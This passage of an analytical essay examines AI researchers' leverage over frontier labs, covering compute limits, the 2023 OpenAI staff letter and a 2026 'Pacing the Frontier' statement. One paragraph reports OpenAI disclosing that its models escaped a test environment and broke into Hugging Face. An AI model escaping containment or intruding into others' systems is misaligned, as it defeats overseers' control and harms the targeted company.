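Limits on compute would slow progress much more. If training compute stopped growing while methods kept improving at their usual rate, effective compute would grow 41 to 70 per cent more slowly on a logarithmic scale, depending on that rate. Chips are also easier to count than ideas. However, Barnett found that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

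The effect of a compute limit also depends on who faces it. A rule that cuts every company's compute by the same proportion slows the field but may leave the order of the companies unchanged. Denying chips only to the follower widens the lead, which makes the leader safer in the race model, though a rise in enmity can cancel this gain. If the lead and enmity both double, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4.

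Researchers might also determine which company leads, while compute determines how fast the whole field moves. Companies would then bid for researchers as fiercely as if researchers set the field's pace, because leading brings customers and investors. But a ban on poaching would hardly slow the field. A limit on compute would slow it and probably raise researchers' pay further, since hiring better researchers would be one of the few ways left to get ahead.

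In this mixed case, staff would have more power over their employer than over the technology. They could make a company change its plans by threatening to join a competitor, but if they carried out the threat, the competitor would do much of the work instead. To slow frontier progress, employees of several companies would have to act together or persuade a government to limit all the companies.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

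OpenAI's employees tested their power after the board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. On Monday Microsoft hired both men to lead a new research team, and OpenAI's staff began circulating a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

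The board resisted at first. The letter's signatories accused it of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the company's mission. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023), Noam Brown, a researcher who had signed the letter, warned that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, expressed regret and joined the call for the board to resign.

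Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and only Adam D'Angelo stayed. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that the agreement also included an independent investigation. Within two days, the staff had got nearly everything they asked for.

OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to quit, but this is little evidence that a few hundred researchers are irreplaceable, because 97 per cent of the workforce had signed the letter, including people with quite ordinary skills. Few companies could survive losing that many employees at once. The threat was also believable because Microsoft had promised to hire everyone and had plenty of chips. *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that Microsoft's hiring of Altman and Brockman had emboldened the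 staff.

The employees had powerful allies too. A venture capital firm reportedly helped draft the petition (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's investors risked losing everything they had put in, so they would have pressed for Altman's return even without the petition.

The staff used their power to restore Altman, the executive most closely associated with bringing AI to market quickly, not to slow AI down. O'Brien describes the board they opposed as having deep reservations about safety, but Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, said the board had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement on safety. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expected Altman's removal to shift the fast pace out of OpenAI rather than reduce it. If the whole team had gone to Microsoft, the move might have delayed frontier work by a few months before largely the same people resumed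 it.

The staff's unity was also temporary. In May 2024, after a run of departures and disputes at the company, Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that the OpenAI of six months earlier looked like a distant memory.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement about AI that automates AI research. They warned that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause or threaten to leave their jobs.

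| | OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 747 at one company | 1,171 at several companies |
| Share of staff | 97% | Roughly 11% at Anthropic and 4 to 7% at OpenAI |
| Addressed to | OpenAI's board | The US government |
| Demand | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Build tools for slowing development if necessary |
| Threat | Join Microsoft | None |

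The shares for 2026 are rough. They combine outside estimates of staff numbers with akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures (2026), which lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134 signatories at that point, 267 were anonymous.

A small minority of staff signed, but they included many of the people the scarcity claim is about. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead OpenAI's research, signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. So did John Schulman of Thinking Machines and several of Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei. Keller Jordan, who developed the Muon optimiser and now works at OpenAI, also signed. Recruiters and sales staff signed too, so not every signatory is a scarce researcher.

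Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but loses ground if it does so alone. This may explain why the signatories appealed to a government instead of using their power against their employers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that companies want a neutral body to verify that everyone has slowed down.

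A security incident may have done as much as the staff to change executives' minds. A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause training. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the statement's aim.

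Pressure on the companies grew in September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to pace development together. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the July statement, then resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Amodei called for a slowdown (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*), and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed (Murphy, 2026). President Trump, however, said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns.

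The clearest change so far came at the end of November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents the essay as a sequel to Amodei's call in September. Amodei had signed the July statement himself, so the delay is weak evidence that staff can force an unwilling chief executive to slow down.

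Researchers may have had more influence on their companies' politics. Curi reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised. OpenAI also backed an Illinois transparency bill and a California bill on independent audits. Employees claimed some credit for the company's friendlier attitude to regulation, while a spokesperson said advances in the technology ultimately drove its positions. Public opinion had also turned against the industry, so executives had their own reasons to compromise.

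Researchers have shown that they can get a chief executive reinstated and help change a company's lobbying, but not yet that they can slow frontier AI progress. They haven't really tried, since a serious test would require many of the most valuable people at several companies to stop the same kind of work at once.

### How automated research would change staff power

Researchers who threaten to stop work have less leverage when AI can do that work. Suppose people and AI agents each do half of a company's research and can replace each other perfectly. If half the people leave, the company loses 25 per cent of its research labour. If agents instead do nine-tenths of the research, it loses only 5 per cent.

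AI agents can't yet replace the people who choose what to work on, so power may first move to a smaller group. Epoch AI expects people with deep research intuition and experience managing research to become more productive, and even better paid, as they direct large numbers of agents. If 20 people directed a company's agents, they could still halt much of its research, while a petition from 1,000 engineers would worry the company less than it does now. The company might also find it easier to satisfy 20 people individually than a whole workforce. The 20 would lose most of their power once AI could choose research directions as well as they do.

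Automating research would also make the security of data centres matter more to companies and governments than employment contracts or visas. A thief who copied the parameters of an AI system that does research, along with its records of past experiments, could take much of a company's knowledge at once, whereas a researcher who leaves can take only what one person remembers.

If fewer people did the research, fewer would notice dangerous shortcuts and be able to object. Coxon could warn the public because he had worked inside two of the companies, and colleagues who were still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. If agents did most of the research, outside inspectors would need access to the agents' experiment records to take over part of that role. Employees have the best chance of securing that access while their companies still depend on them. Schulman wrote beside his signature that he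 would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the US government gets involved.
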